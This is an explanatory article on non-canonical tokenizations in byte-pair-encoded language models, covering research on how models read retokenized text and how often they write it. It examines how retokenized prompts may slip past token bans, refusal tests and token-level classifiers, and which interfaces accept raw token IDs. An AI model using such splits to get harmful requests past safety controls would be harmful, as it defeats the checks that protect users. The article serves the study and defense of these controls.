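# Non-canonical tokenizations and the limits of token-level safety controls

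## How one text can have many token sequences

A language model's input and output are lists of token IDs, numbers that each stand for one item in a fixed vocabulary of text fragments. A separate program, the tokenizer, translates between text and IDs. For any given text, it produces one particular list, called the canonical tokenization. Because the vocabulary contains overlapping fragments, such as "cat", "c" and "at", other lists of IDs, called non-canonical tokenizations, spell out exactly the same text. A standard tokenizer never produces these, so they never appear in training data, but a model can still receive or write one.

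Several safety controls treat a text and its canonical tokenization as the same thing. Developers ban a word by blocking the token that spells it, score a text by the probability of its canonical tokens, and test refusals on canonically tokenized prompts. If the same text enters or leaves the model as a different token sequence, the control may not apply to it. How much this matters varies a lot between controls, mostly because of how tokenizers work.

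### Byte-pair encoding

Most current language models use a method called byte-pair encoding. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it from a compression algorithm of 1994. Translation systems of the time had a fixed list of perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle a word outside it. A vocabulary of fragments gets around this, because a system can build a rare word out of common pieces. The tokenizer learns its pieces once, from a large body of text:

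1. Split the text into the smallest units. These were characters in the 2015 version and are usually bytes now (a byte is the unit in which computers store text; an English letter takes one).
2. Count every pair of neighbouring units and find the most frequent pair.
3. Join that pair into a new unit wherever it occurs, add the new unit to the vocabulary, and record the merge at the end of a list.
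4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a chosen number of merges, typically tens of thousands.

Sennrich and colleagues give a toy dictionary of four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. The procedure first joins "r" to the end-of-word mark, then "l" to "o", then "lo" to "w", then "e" to the word-final "r". "Lower" is not in the dictionary, but these four merges turn it into two tokens, `low` and `er`.

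Encoding a new text involves no more counting. The tokenizer splits the text into its smallest units and applies the recorded merges in the order in which it learned them, until none applies. The same text therefore always gives the same tokens. Merges also stop at the spaces between words, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, point out, so a given word normally gets the same tokens in every sentence. (A word's leading space usually belongs to its first token. The underscore in `_cat` stands for that space.)

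The order of the merges produces some odd splits. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, splits "Thing" into `T` and `hing`. A person would probably choose `Th` and `ing`, which are also GPT-2 tokens. GPT-2 numbers its merged tokens in the order they were learned, and `hing` is number 722 while `Th` is number 817, so the tokenizer joins "h" to "ing" before it can join "T" to "h".

Each merge adds a unit to the vocabulary and removes none. Sennrich and colleagues therefore give the final vocabulary size as the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges, though they left some infrequent units out of their own translation network. When a tokenizer learns `_cat`, the smaller pieces it merged to make `_cat` keep their own IDs. A model that can read or write `_cat` can also read or write those pieces, which makes non-canonical tokenizations possible.

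### Encoding, decoding and the canonical sequence

*The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) defines a tokenizer as an encoder, which maps text to token sequences, paired with a decoder, which maps token sequences back to text. The definition allows either map to be random, and some training methods do randomize the encoder, but ordinary language models use deterministic tokenizers.

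Decoding is simpler than encoding. The decoder looks up the fragment for each ID and joins the fragments in order. Encoding a text and then decoding it returns the original, because merges join neighbouring fragments without dropping, changing or reordering anything. If τ is the encoder and κ is the decoder, then κ(τ(x)) = x for every text x.

Decoding a token sequence and then encoding the resulting text may not return the original tokens. Decoding joins the tokens into a string without recording the boundaries between them, and the encoder then starts from single bytes and sets boundaries according to its merge list. In one GPT-2 example from *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the sequence `th`, `e` (IDs 400 and 68) decodes to "the", but encoding "the" gives the single token 1169.

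A token sequence t is canonical if τ(κ(t)) = t, that is, if decoding it to text and encoding that text again gives back the same sequence. Otherwise it is non-canonical. This round trip is called re-encoding, and comparing a sequence with its re-encoding is a canonicality check. For byte-pair encoding, Vieira and colleagues prove that a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical, provided that each vocabulary item is canonical by itself. A program can therefore check a sequence as it grows by looking only at the newest token and the one before it. The proof covers only the merging step. Real tokenizers first cut text into chunks using hand-written rules, and an accurate check has to reproduce those rules exactly.

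Many characters outside English take several bytes (an emoji commonly takes four), and a token may hold only some of a character's bytes. Such a token is not valid text when decoded alone, and Vieira and colleagues warn that common software packages silently drop or replace the broken part. A canonicality check built on those packages compares the model's tokens with the encoding of a slightly different text, so the check has to run on the raw bytes instead.

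*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) measures how far a tokenization is from the canonical one by its depth, the number of tokens it has beyond the canonical count. Depth is useful, but it does not replace checking whether a sequence is canonical, because a non-canonical sequence can have depth zero. Meta's Llama 3.1 splits the number 1000000 from the left, into `100`, `000`, `0`. The grouping a person would use, `1`, `000`, `000`, is non-canonical but also has three tokens. Depth can also be negative. In GPT-2, the two tokens `Th`, `inging` re-encode as three, `T`, `hing`, `ing`.

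### Counting the tokenizations of one word

Suppose a tokenizer has a vocabulary of eight tokens: `_`, `c`, `a`, `t`, `_c`, `at`, `cat` and `_cat`. Its merge list joins `a` with `t`, then `c` with `at`, then `_` with `cat`, and last `_` with `c`. Given the text `_cat`, the encoder applies the first three merges and produces the single token `_cat`, so that is the canonical tokenization.

To count all of them, number the positions between characters from 0, before the underscore, to 4, after the "t". Let N(i) be the number of ways to spell the rest of the text from position i onward. Some token has to come first, and whatever position it ends at, the remainder is a smaller instance of the same problem. So

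N(i) = the sum of N(end) over all tokens that match the text starting at i,

with N(4) = 1, since there is one way to spell nothing. Working backwards:

- N(3) = 1. Only `t` fits.
- N(2) = N(3) + N(4) = 1 + 1 = 2, from `a` and `at`.
- N(1) = N(2) + N(4) = 2 + 1 = 3, from `c` and `cat`.
- N(0) = N(1) + N(2) + N(4) = 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, from `_`, `_c` and `_cat`.

| Tokenization | Tokens | Depth |
|---|---|---|
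| `_cat` (canonical) | 1 | 0 |
| `_`, `cat` | 2 | 1 |
| `_c`, `at` | 2 | 1 |
| `_`, `c`, `at` | 3 | 2 |
| `_c`, `a`, `t` | 3 | 2 |
| `_`, `c`, `a`, `t` | 4 | 3 |

Counting the possible cuts confirms the total. Four characters have three gaps between them, and each gap is either a boundary or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to cut the text. Two of the eight need `ca` or `_ca`, which the vocabulary lacks, which leaves six.

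The number of tokenizations grows quickly with the length of the text. No token in this vocabulary spans the boundary between one `_cat` and the next, so `_cat_cat` has 6 × 6 = 36 tokenizations, and ten copies in a row, only forty characters, have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. The number also grows quickly with real vocabularies, because any token that came from a merge can split back into the two units that formed it, independently of the rest of the text. A text whose canonical tokenization contains k merged tokens therefore has at least 2ᵏ tokenizations, and k grows roughly in proportion to length. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) count 78 tokenizations of the short string "Hello, world" in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*.

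The recursion counts the sequences in one pass through the text, however many there are. Listing them one by one is infeasible for anything longer than a phrase, so nobody can test a control on every tokenization of a paragraph or keep a blocklist of them all. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that summing a model's probabilities over all the tokenizations is also computationally hard.

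Zheng and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models keep much of their benchmark performance on non-canonical token sequences, so these sequences matter in practice.

### Same bytes, different bytes

A retokenized prompt has the same text as the ordinary prompt, byte for byte, but is given to the model in a non-canonical tokenization.

Misspellings, hyphens between letters, invisible characters and ciphers change the text of a prompt, whereas retokenization keeps an ordinary text and changes only its tokens. The tokenizer encodes the altered text in the normal way, so the result is the canonical tokenization of a different string. Like retokenization, these changes often give the model short, unusual tokens and can get past safety training. Wolf and colleagues describe the difference by treating an input as a pair, a text and a token sequence for that text. Most known attacks make the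 text unusual but leave its tokenization canonical.

Writers often cite results about misspelled or enciphered prompts as evidence about retokenized ones. This mistake matters because the remedies hardly overlap. Re-encoding restores a retokenized prompt to its canonical tokens but leaves a misspelled one unchanged, and a canonicality check catches only the retokenized prompt. A filter that reads text might detect the misspelling, but it can't detect retokenization, which leaves the text unchanged. A model may process the two kinds of prompt in related ways (Zheng and colleagues suspect that models treat non-canonical tokens as misspelled text), but that hypothesis needs its own evidence.

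Engineers run into the same confusion when they train models by reinforcement learning. They often store a model's output as text and encode it again for the training step, and the tokens do not always match. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, describes a model that wrote "HAVING" as `H`, `AVING` and a tokenizer that later returned `HAV`, `ING` for the same bytes. The post also uses the term "retokenization drift" for two causes that change the text itself. Software that parses a model's tool request and writes it out again may alter the spacing or even repair errors, and different programs wrap a conversation in different formatting. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, a documentation page on the same training problem, treats these causes separately. Its example of pure re-encoding is `_Ski`, `nny`, which can come back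 as the single token `_Skinny` or as `_Skin`, `ny`.

### Who controls the token IDs

Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights has full control over its input tokens. For example, the serving program vLLM accepts a prompt as a list of token IDs, so the input doesn't need to pass through a tokenizer. vLLM's *LLM Inputs* documents this format alongside the ordinary text prompt.

Some hosted services also accept token IDs. According to its reference page, OpenAI's completions interface accepts a prompt as a string or an array of tokens. The models named on that page are old: gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002.

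The model also produces token IDs when it writes. At each step it assigns a probability to every item in the vocabulary, and standard sampling does not rule out items that would make the sequence non-canonical. Their probabilities are typically small but, as Vieira and colleagues note, never zero. Any non-canonical stretch the model writes then becomes part of its own context.

The software around the model determines whether a non-canonical stretch lasts beyond the current reply. A program that stores the conversation as text re-encodes it for the next turn, which replaces the unusual tokens with the canonical ones. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) advises against re-encoding in training, with the rule "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". Under that rule, if a model writes `he`, `llo` where the tokenizer would give `hello`, the two tokens stay in the record. The advice is sound for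 training, since the update should apply to the tokens the model sampled, but it also means that non-canonical sequences persist from turn to turn in systems that follow it.

A user who can send only text cannot choose the tokenization, because the service encodes the text canonically even if the user rewords or misspells the prompt. The user may not be able to see the tokens either. According to Microsoft's documentation for Agent Lightning, a framework for training agents, OpenAI's public interface exposes log-probabilities but no token IDs. Retokenized prompts are therefore mostly not a practical worry for a closed chat service, where non-canonical sequences are more likely to come from the model's own output. With open-weight models, both sources are a concern.

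NVIDIA's page breaks a single request into steps, which show where a control can act. The server formats the incoming messages into one string and encodes it into prompt IDs. The model takes those and generates new IDs, which the server decodes into text and parses into a reply. A canonicality check on prompts would act on the input tokens, as would a classifier that reads the model's internal activations at each prompt token. A ban on particular tokens acts on the output tokens. Word filters and most monitors work on the stored text, which no longer has token boundaries. A monitor that is itself a language model has to encode that text again, so it gets the canonical sequence regardless of which tokens the first model received or generated.

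## Do models understand text split in unfamiliar ways?

A token's ID carries no information about its spelling, and models are trained only on canonical sequences. A model therefore has no direct way to learn that `_c`, `at` means the same as `_cat`, and it might not understand a retokenized prompt. If so, a harmful request that got past a safety control in this form would be less dangerous, because the model couldn't understand it.

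In experiments, small open models usually understand a retokenized prompt and do the task, though somewhat less well than with the standard tokenization. The drop in performance varies a great deal between models, languages and even single words.

### Scores on ordinary benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues ran the broadest test in English, on three instruction-tuned models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. (Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with good responses, and 7B means seven billion parameters.) They used 20 benchmarks, 11 multiple-choice and nine with short free-form answers, on subjects from school science to competition mathematics. Each model answered the questions in their canonical tokenization and in two others. The random version split the canonical tokens into smaller ones, with every possible split equally likely. The character version made each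 character its own token.

The table gives retention, which is the score on the retokenized questions as a percentage of the canonical score, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models rank in the same order by ordinary accuracy, so stronger models seem to be more robust, though this is based on only three models. The averages also combine very different results. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen-2.5 fell from 87.3% to 81.2% when the text was split randomly and to 78.8% when it was split into characters, while OLMo-2 fell from 73.9% to 50.8% and 38.1%. On DROP, a reading test with the relevant passage in the prompt, no model lost more than 7.6 points, even when the text was split into characters.

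Retention makes some of the multiple-choice results look better than they are because it doesn't account for guessing. OLMo-2 scored 85.4% on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, and 36.4% on the character version, a retention of 43%. But guessing gives about 25%, so OLMo-2 kept 11 of its 60 points above chance, or 19%. The correction hardly matters for Qwen-2.5, which went from 94.4% to 90.8%. So it is fair to say that Qwen-2.5 can handle non-canonical input, but saying the same of OLMo-2 overstates its ability.

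Finer splits generally do more damage. Zheng and colleagues varied how finely they split the text by randomly skipping merges during encoding. Average retention fell as the token sequences grew longer relative to the canonical ones.

### Tasks where a different split helps

The canonical tokenization is not always the best one for the task. Zheng and colleagues found four tasks on which Llama-3.1-8B did better with another, without any extra training:

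| Task | Canonical | Alternative | Alternative split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% | Characters |
| Finding words to fit an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% | Characters |
| Choosing the right description of some code | 68.6% | 82.9% | Characters |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% | Digits in threes from the right |

Splitting text into characters helps models count letters because the letters are otherwise hidden inside the tokens, but the gain on code is harder to explain.

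The most striking result is in arithmetic, where grouping digits from the right instead of the left nearly doubled accuracy without adding any tokens. Llama usually groups from the left, so 8492079913 becomes `849`, `207`, `991`, `3`. Grouping from the right gives `8`, `492`, `079`, `913`. These groups always line up with billions, millions, thousands and ones, while the place value of a left-aligned group depends on the length of the number.

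These gains imply that Llama-3.1 is using the information in the new tokens, because noise would not improve its arithmetic. Retention scores can't show this, since a model might keep most of its score by treating unfamiliar tokens as noise and guessing around them.

### Why base models answer in gibberish

A base model has learned only to continue text, without any instruction tuning. Zheng and colleagues gave base models everyday requests split into single characters, with the labels "Question" and "Answer" around them, and the replies were garbled. When one request mentioned guests at home and asked for a recipe for canjeero, a flatbread, the reply began "I aam glade tio hear" and continued with similar misspellings about enjoying having guests. Even the best base model produced common English words only 32% of the time. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the first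 stage of instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example responses.

The canjeero reply is garbled but on topic, and Zheng and colleagues base their explanation on this. They think base and instruction-tuned models both recognize the words but treat them as misspelled. A base model continues in the style of the text it is given, so it misspells words too. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however badly a request is written.

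Two small tests with 500 common words support this account. In the first, the models had to repeat a word given as single characters, correcting any typos. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.8% and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%, so even the base model can read most of the words. In the second, the models saw a real misspelling in canonical tokens next to a correctly spelled word in single characters, and had to pick the misspelling. They scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This fits the account, but a model that was bad at spotting misspellings would get the same score.

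The researchers then looked for the part of instruction tuning that makes the difference. They trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on a set of instructions and responses, and it learned to answer character-level prompts fluently, with a spelling score of 0.786 (the share of its words found in a list of common ones). Then they repeated the training with one change at a time:

- Normally only the response counts towards the training loss. They counted the instruction as well, as in pretraining. The model still answered fluently.
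- They replaced the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels. It still answered fluently.
- They removed all markers and ran the instruction and the response together. The spelling score dropped to 0.070.
- They kept the chat format but filled it with responses cut in two, so that the second turn merely continued the first. The score was 0.181.

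So the model needs a visible boundary and training in which the text after it is a reply rather than a continuation. The misspelling account predicts this, because a reply, unlike a continuation, need not copy the style of the request. Any other account in which the model learns to keep its own style separate from the user's would predict the same. The experiment also covers only one very small model and one dataset, and it shows only what a model needs to write fluently.

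The evidence also doesn't show that instruction tuning creates the understanding. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) tested OLMo-2-7B at different stages of training on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. Its success on retokenized problems rose slowly during pretraining and jumped at supervised fine-tuning. Its success on the canonical versions jumped at the same time, so much of the improvement seems to come from getting better at the task, and only some of it, if any, from getting better with unfamiliar tokenizations.

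### How models put words back together

Models can read these sequences partly because learning how tokens are spelled already helps them predict ordinary text. GPT-2, for example, has a single token for `_dictionary` but splits "dictionaries" into `_diction` and `aries`. The two words share no tokens, and Zheng and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that spelling is a general way to learn that they are related. Rare words also give models constant practice in assembling words from fragments.

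Researchers can observe this inside the model. A model passes its input through a stack of layers, around 30 in models of this size. At each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which every layer updates. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that are single tokens for Llama-2-7B and split them at random into two to five pieces. At each layer, they checked which vocabulary item the hidden state at the last piece most resembled. By the middle layers, it was the original word more than 80% of the time, and 93.2% of the words appeared in at least one layer. They also studied words that the tokenizer normally splits. In the first two layers, attention moves information from the earlier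 pieces to the position of the last one. The feed-forward steps then add a representation of the complete word, which they could detect for 85% of the words.

The same study complicates the misspelling account. When Kaplan and colleagues introduced real typos, the model recovered the intended word only about 40% of the time at the best layer, and 66% of the words in at least one layer. Some difference is to be expected, because a typo destroys information that a split preserves. But the result means that a model can fail to tell a split word from a misspelled one when asked, and still process the two quite differently. However, Wolf and colleagues found that training models to respond consistently to retokenized prompts also made them more robust to random character substitutions, which the training did not include. I think "models see misspellings" captures a real overlap but is too strong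 as a literal description.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) extended this work to text split into single characters, testing Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Its recovery score is the share of a text's distinct canonical tokens that appear among the five closest vocabulary items at any character position. At the best layer, the score ranged from 51.1% to 96.8% across models and benchmarks.

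To test whether the model uses the words found in its hidden states, Yang and colleagues removed them. If h is the hidden state at one of a word's characters and w is the direction that represents the word, they replaced h with h − ⟨h, w⟩w, which subtracts the part of h that points along w. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this from the early layers onwards, but hardly at all when they started in the late layers, presumably because the model had already used the words by then.

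Blocking attention between characters of the same word in the early layers reduced both the recovery score and the accuracy. For example, a model that received "What is the capital of France?" in single characters gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. With attention blocked only among the letters of "France", the probability of "Paris" fell to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still had the information that the answer was a capital city, but had mostly lost the information about which country it was in.

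Rebuilding words seems necessary, but it isn't enough. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5-7B had a recovery score of 53.8% and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B had a score of 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Mistral-7B recovered words much as Qwen did, but its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, the level of guessing. Yang and colleagues could not trace these differences between model families to any one design feature.

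A model that recovers the words from an unfamiliar tokenization still doesn't end up in the same internal state as it would from the canonical one. Jain and colleagues compared the hidden state at the end of a canonical prompt with the states produced by retokenized versions of it. Over the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B, the average distance from the canonical state shrank in most layers, as did the spread among the retokenized versions, but neither disappeared. At the final layer, the average distance grew, though some of that growth may come from a change in scale, because only a normalization step separates this measurement from the one before it. The model computes its next-token probabilities from this final state, so the remaining differences can affect what it writes.

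The differences can be small enough to leave the content almost intact. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B a retokenized passage followed by the same passage in canonical tokens. They measured how well the model predicted the canonical copy using surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of a token's probability, in units called nats. Average surprisal was about 2.5 nats per token without the retokenized copy, equivalent to a probability of 8%, and 0.06 nats with it, or about 94%. They told the model in the prompt that the two texts were identical, so the experiment measures copying from one tokenization to another more than comprehension, but the model could not have done this if the retokenized text had been gibberish to it.

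### The effect of a single split

Benchmark averages also hide differences between individual splits. Wolf and colleagues took 20 short sentences and tried every way of splitting one canonical token into two, which gave 526 splits. For each split, they measured the negative log-likelihood that the base model OLMo-2-7B assigned to a fixed continuation, the target. A higher value means that the model assigns the target a lower probability.

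The median split raised the value by 0.11 nats, which reduces the target's probability by about a tenth. But 39.2% of the splits lowered the value, making the target more likely than after the canonical text. The largest increase, 4.02 nats, came from splitting "river" into `riv`, `er` in the sentence "The river had carved a deep canyon over", and it divided the target's probability by more than fifty. Among the splits that raised the value, the tenth with the largest increases accounted for a third of the total increase.

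Nobody can yet predict which splits these will be. Wolf and colleagues tried seven features, including word frequency, word length and the position of the cut. Together with the identity of the sentence, these features explained only about a fifth of the variation. Code was more sensitive than prose, with a median increase of 0.29 nats compared with 0.13.

Depth is only a rough guide to the damage, and two prompts at the same depth can affect the model very differently. In a second experiment, Wolf and colleagues added random splits one at a time to 16 of the sentences, up to a depth of 20. In every sentence, the target became less likely on average as depth increased, but this common trend accounted for only 36% of the variance. Differences between sentences accounted for another 43%, and the choice of splits within a sentence for 21%. Each further split tended to do more damage than the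 one before in nine sentences and less in four, with no clear trend in the other three.

Instruction tuning also changes where a model is sensitive to splits. When Wolf and colleagues repeated the single splits on fine-tuned models, about 10% to 44% of the base model's pattern of sensitivity remained, depending on the model family. A developer who found certain splits harmless in one version of a model would have to test them again in the next.

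Performance on whole tasks is also uneven. Jain and colleagues tried 256 retokenizations for each of several programming problems. For one problem, 13 of them led to a working program, and for each of three others, only one did. Across HumanEval, OLMo-2-7B solved some problems only when the prompt was retokenized, even though retokenization lowered its overall success rate.

### Differences between languages

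Most of this evidence is in English, which is probably the easiest case because English dominates the text used to build tokenizers and train models. Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5-7B on two Chinese benchmarks split into single characters, and its scores fell by only 3.6 and 2.0 points. But Chinese is one of the languages in which models are more robust to unfamiliar splits.

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. The table gives the average loss as a percentage of the canonical score.

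| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost about half as much, 12.3%, with random splits in Zheng and colleagues' English tests. The comparison is only approximate because the benchmarks differ.

Longer sequences might be to blame, since splitting tokens makes a prompt longer. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated a set of science questions using only tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical ones. Accuracy barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) and Chinese (86.9% to 86.7%). It fell more in Hungarian (78.9% to 71.1%), Arabic (78.3% to 73.0%) and Basque (45.6% to 41.1%), and rose slightly in French.

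Ghosh and Jyothi's conclusion that the loss largely persists at equal length looks too strong. The equal-length loss averages about 2.8 points over the 24 languages they list, compared with 6.5 points for random splits of any length on the same questions. Length may not explain that difference, because a tokenization of nearly canonical length also changes fewer boundaries. Still, the results show that moving a few boundaries can lower a model's score by several points in Hungarian and barely change it in English.

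The authors link the differences to fragmentation, the number of tokens that the tokenizer normally uses per word. Languages with more fragmented words tend to have larger losses, though the study can't separate this effect from that of the amount of training text in each language. The pattern breaks down when words are already so fragmented that there is little left to split. Qwen's tokenizer cuts Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical test sentence has only about 13 tokenizations, compared with around 10⁶⁰ under Gemma's tokenizer. Qwen3-8B lost less than two points in Gujarati, while Gemma-3-12B lost more than ten when the text was split into single characters. Qwen's small loss is weak evidence of robustness, since the retokenized prompts were nearly the same as the canonical ones.

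The multilingual results also differ from the English ones on which tasks suffer more. In English, Zheng and colleagues found that models kept more of their score on short-answer tasks than on multiple-choice tasks. They suggested that a model writing a longer answer benefits from its own canonical tokens, which soon make up the recent context. Ghosh and Jyothi's multilingual tests showed the reverse on average. Either the suggested explanation is wrong or other differences between the tasks outweigh this benefit.

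### What "understands" means here

These studies all used small open models, mostly with between one and 14 billion parameters, because researchers can feed such models any token IDs and inspect their hidden states. None of the studies tested the leading commercial models, which are much more capable.

Within a model family, larger models handle unfamiliar splits better. When ARC-Easy was split into single characters, Yang and colleagues measured losses of 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points for Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Gemma-2 lost 33.7 points at 2 billion parameters and 3.5 at 9 billion. Size is a poor guide when comparing different families. Jain and colleagues found a much wider gap between canonical and retokenized performance in Gemma 3 27B than in Qwen3-8B. Still, the leading models can probably read retokenized text, given how well some 7B models do it.

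The better models can reasonably be said to understand retokenized text, in that they recover most of the words and can usually carry out the task. This does not mean that they recognize the text as correctly spelled or treat it as the same input. The hidden states differ, and so do the next-token probabilities, sometimes drastically after a single split. A high benchmark score on retokenized questions is therefore no evidence that a model's other behaviour, including its refusal of harmful requests, carries over. If anything, it is a reason to check, because a model that can still answer science questions can probably still follow harmful instructions.

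## Do models write non-canonical sequences themselves?

Models do write non-canonical sequences, at a rate that depends heavily on the language, the sampling method and the length of the output. Often fewer than one in a hundred outputs contains a non-canonical stretch when open models answer in English, but the share can exceed one in three when they translate into Turkish or Swahili.

### How a slip happens

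Ordinary sampling doesn't enforce the tokenizer's merge list, so a model can write two tokens in a row that the tokenizer would have joined. Training only gives the model a strong tendency to avoid such pairs. For example, Qwen2.5 has a single token for "The", so `he` never follows `T` within a word in its training text.

A model can also produce a non-canonical sequence because the sampler draws one token at a time and can't take any back. Vieira and colleagues listed the non-canonical pairs that three GPT-2 and three Llama models write most often. The smallest GPT-2 writes `_normal`, `ized` about once in 1,700 texts, although its vocabulary has a single token for "normalized". `_normal` is a reasonable token in many sentences, but once the model has written it, every way to finish "normalized" is non-canonical. `_polite`, `ly` and `_Congress`, `man`, from the largest GPT-2, seem to arise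 the same way. Many other pairs on the lists don't, and Vieira and colleagues found no clear pattern in which ones a model gets wrong.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* that once an output becomes non-canonical, no later token can make it canonical again. The proof covers byte-pair encoding and two other common types of tokenizer. With byte-pair encoding, one non-canonical pair of tokens makes the whole output non-canonical, and later tokens don't change that pair. (There are small exceptions around spaces and English contractions.) Longer outputs are therefore more likely to be non-canonical.

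### Rates per token and per output

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often re-encoding changes a model's output tokens, as part of studying its effect on training. They gave four models 256 prompts in each of three settings, sampled eight outputs per prompt, and compared each output's tokens with the re-encoding of its text. The table gives the share of outputs whose tokens changed. GSM8K, the set of school maths problems from the previous section, appears with and without the chat format.

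| Model | Three-digit addition | GSM8K | GSM8K, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

The changes never exceeded 0.08% of tokens in any setting. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so anyone comparing studies has to check which one each study reports.

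The difference between the per-token and per-output rates grows with length. If each token has an independent chance p of being non-canonical, an output of n tokens contains at least one non-canonical token with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01% and n = 2,000, that is about 18%. A check that rejected every non-canonical output would then reject nearly a fifth of the model's outputs of that length, even with no attacker involved.

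Slips are not quite independent. At 0.08% per token, the formula predicts that about 15% of 200-token outputs are affected, roughly three times the highest share that Dong and Qin found. Some of their outputs were shorter than 200 tokens, the limit on GSM8K, which may explain part of the gap. But the main reason is probably that non-canonical tokens come in groups. The 219 affected outputs contained 274 separate slips and averaged 2.6 non-canonical tokens each, so the average slip involves about two tokens.

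In 201 of the 274 slips, the model split the text into more tokens than the tokenizer would have. In another 65, the number of tokens was the same but a boundary had moved, and in the remaining eight the model used fewer tokens.

Brendan Long reported informal measurements in comments on the forum LessWrong, where between 0 and 5% of tokens were non-canonical, depending on the context, with almost none for English prompts. The top of that range is about sixty times Dong and Qin's highest rate. At 5% per token, nearly every output of 100 tokens would contain a non-canonical token, so a rate that high can only occur in unusual contexts. Still, Dong and Qin tested only arithmetic and English maths problems, and models do produce far more non-canonical tokens in other languages.

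### Languages, tasks and samplers

Chatzi and colleagues studied non-canonical outputs because of their effect on pricing. Commercial services charge per token, so two customers can receive the same text and pay different amounts if the model generated it as different tokens. In a German translation by Qwen2.5-7B, the same sentence took 26 tokens in one output and 28 in another.

To measure how common this is, they asked models to translate, rephrase or correct the spelling of short Wikipedia texts in several languages. For the spelling task, they first replaced about a tenth of the lowercase letters at random. They ran each of 100 prompts 100 times. The table shows the share of non-canonical outputs for the two tasks that included English.

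| Language | Rephrasing, Llama-3.1-8B | Rephrasing, Qwen2.5-7B | Spelling, Llama-3.1-8B | Spelling, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2% | 0.7% | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| French | 2.2% | 3.7% | 11.8% | 18.4% |
| Portuguese | 2.2% | 3.0% | 11.9% | 16.8% |
| German | 5.7% | 4.9% | 10.4% | 19.0% |
| Swahili | 10.3% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Turkish | 17.0% | 17.0% | 26.8% | 33.4% |

English has the lowest rate in every column. The highest rate in the study was 44.4%, for Qwen's translations into Turkish. If those outputs had about 50 tokens each, the rate would be roughly 1.2% per token, many times the rates for English maths but still well below Long's upper figure. One likely cause is that tokenizers have fewer whole-word tokens for these languages, so models assemble more words from fragments and have more chances to choose the wrong ones. The study covers only languages in the Latin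 script. In most other scripts, according to Chatzi and colleagues, tokens very often hold at most one character, which leaves few alternative tokenizations.

The spelling task suggests that unusual words matter too. In English, Llama's non-canonical rate was 5.5% when correcting misspelled text and 0.2% when rephrasing ordinary text. The tokenizer splits a misspelled word into small fragments. Perhaps the model copies the first fragment and then completes the word correctly, which would produce a correctly spelled word in non-canonical tokens. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

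The choice of sampler probably also makes a large difference. On English maths problems, Chatzi and colleagues found non-canonical tokens in 4.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, whereas Dong and Qin found them in 0.24% of the same model's answers to similar problems, and in 0.05% with the chat format. Chatzi and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, while Dong and Qin kept only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, a common setting that removes most of the rare tokens. Dong and Qin also cut answers off at 200 tokens, so the sampler may not account for the whole difference.

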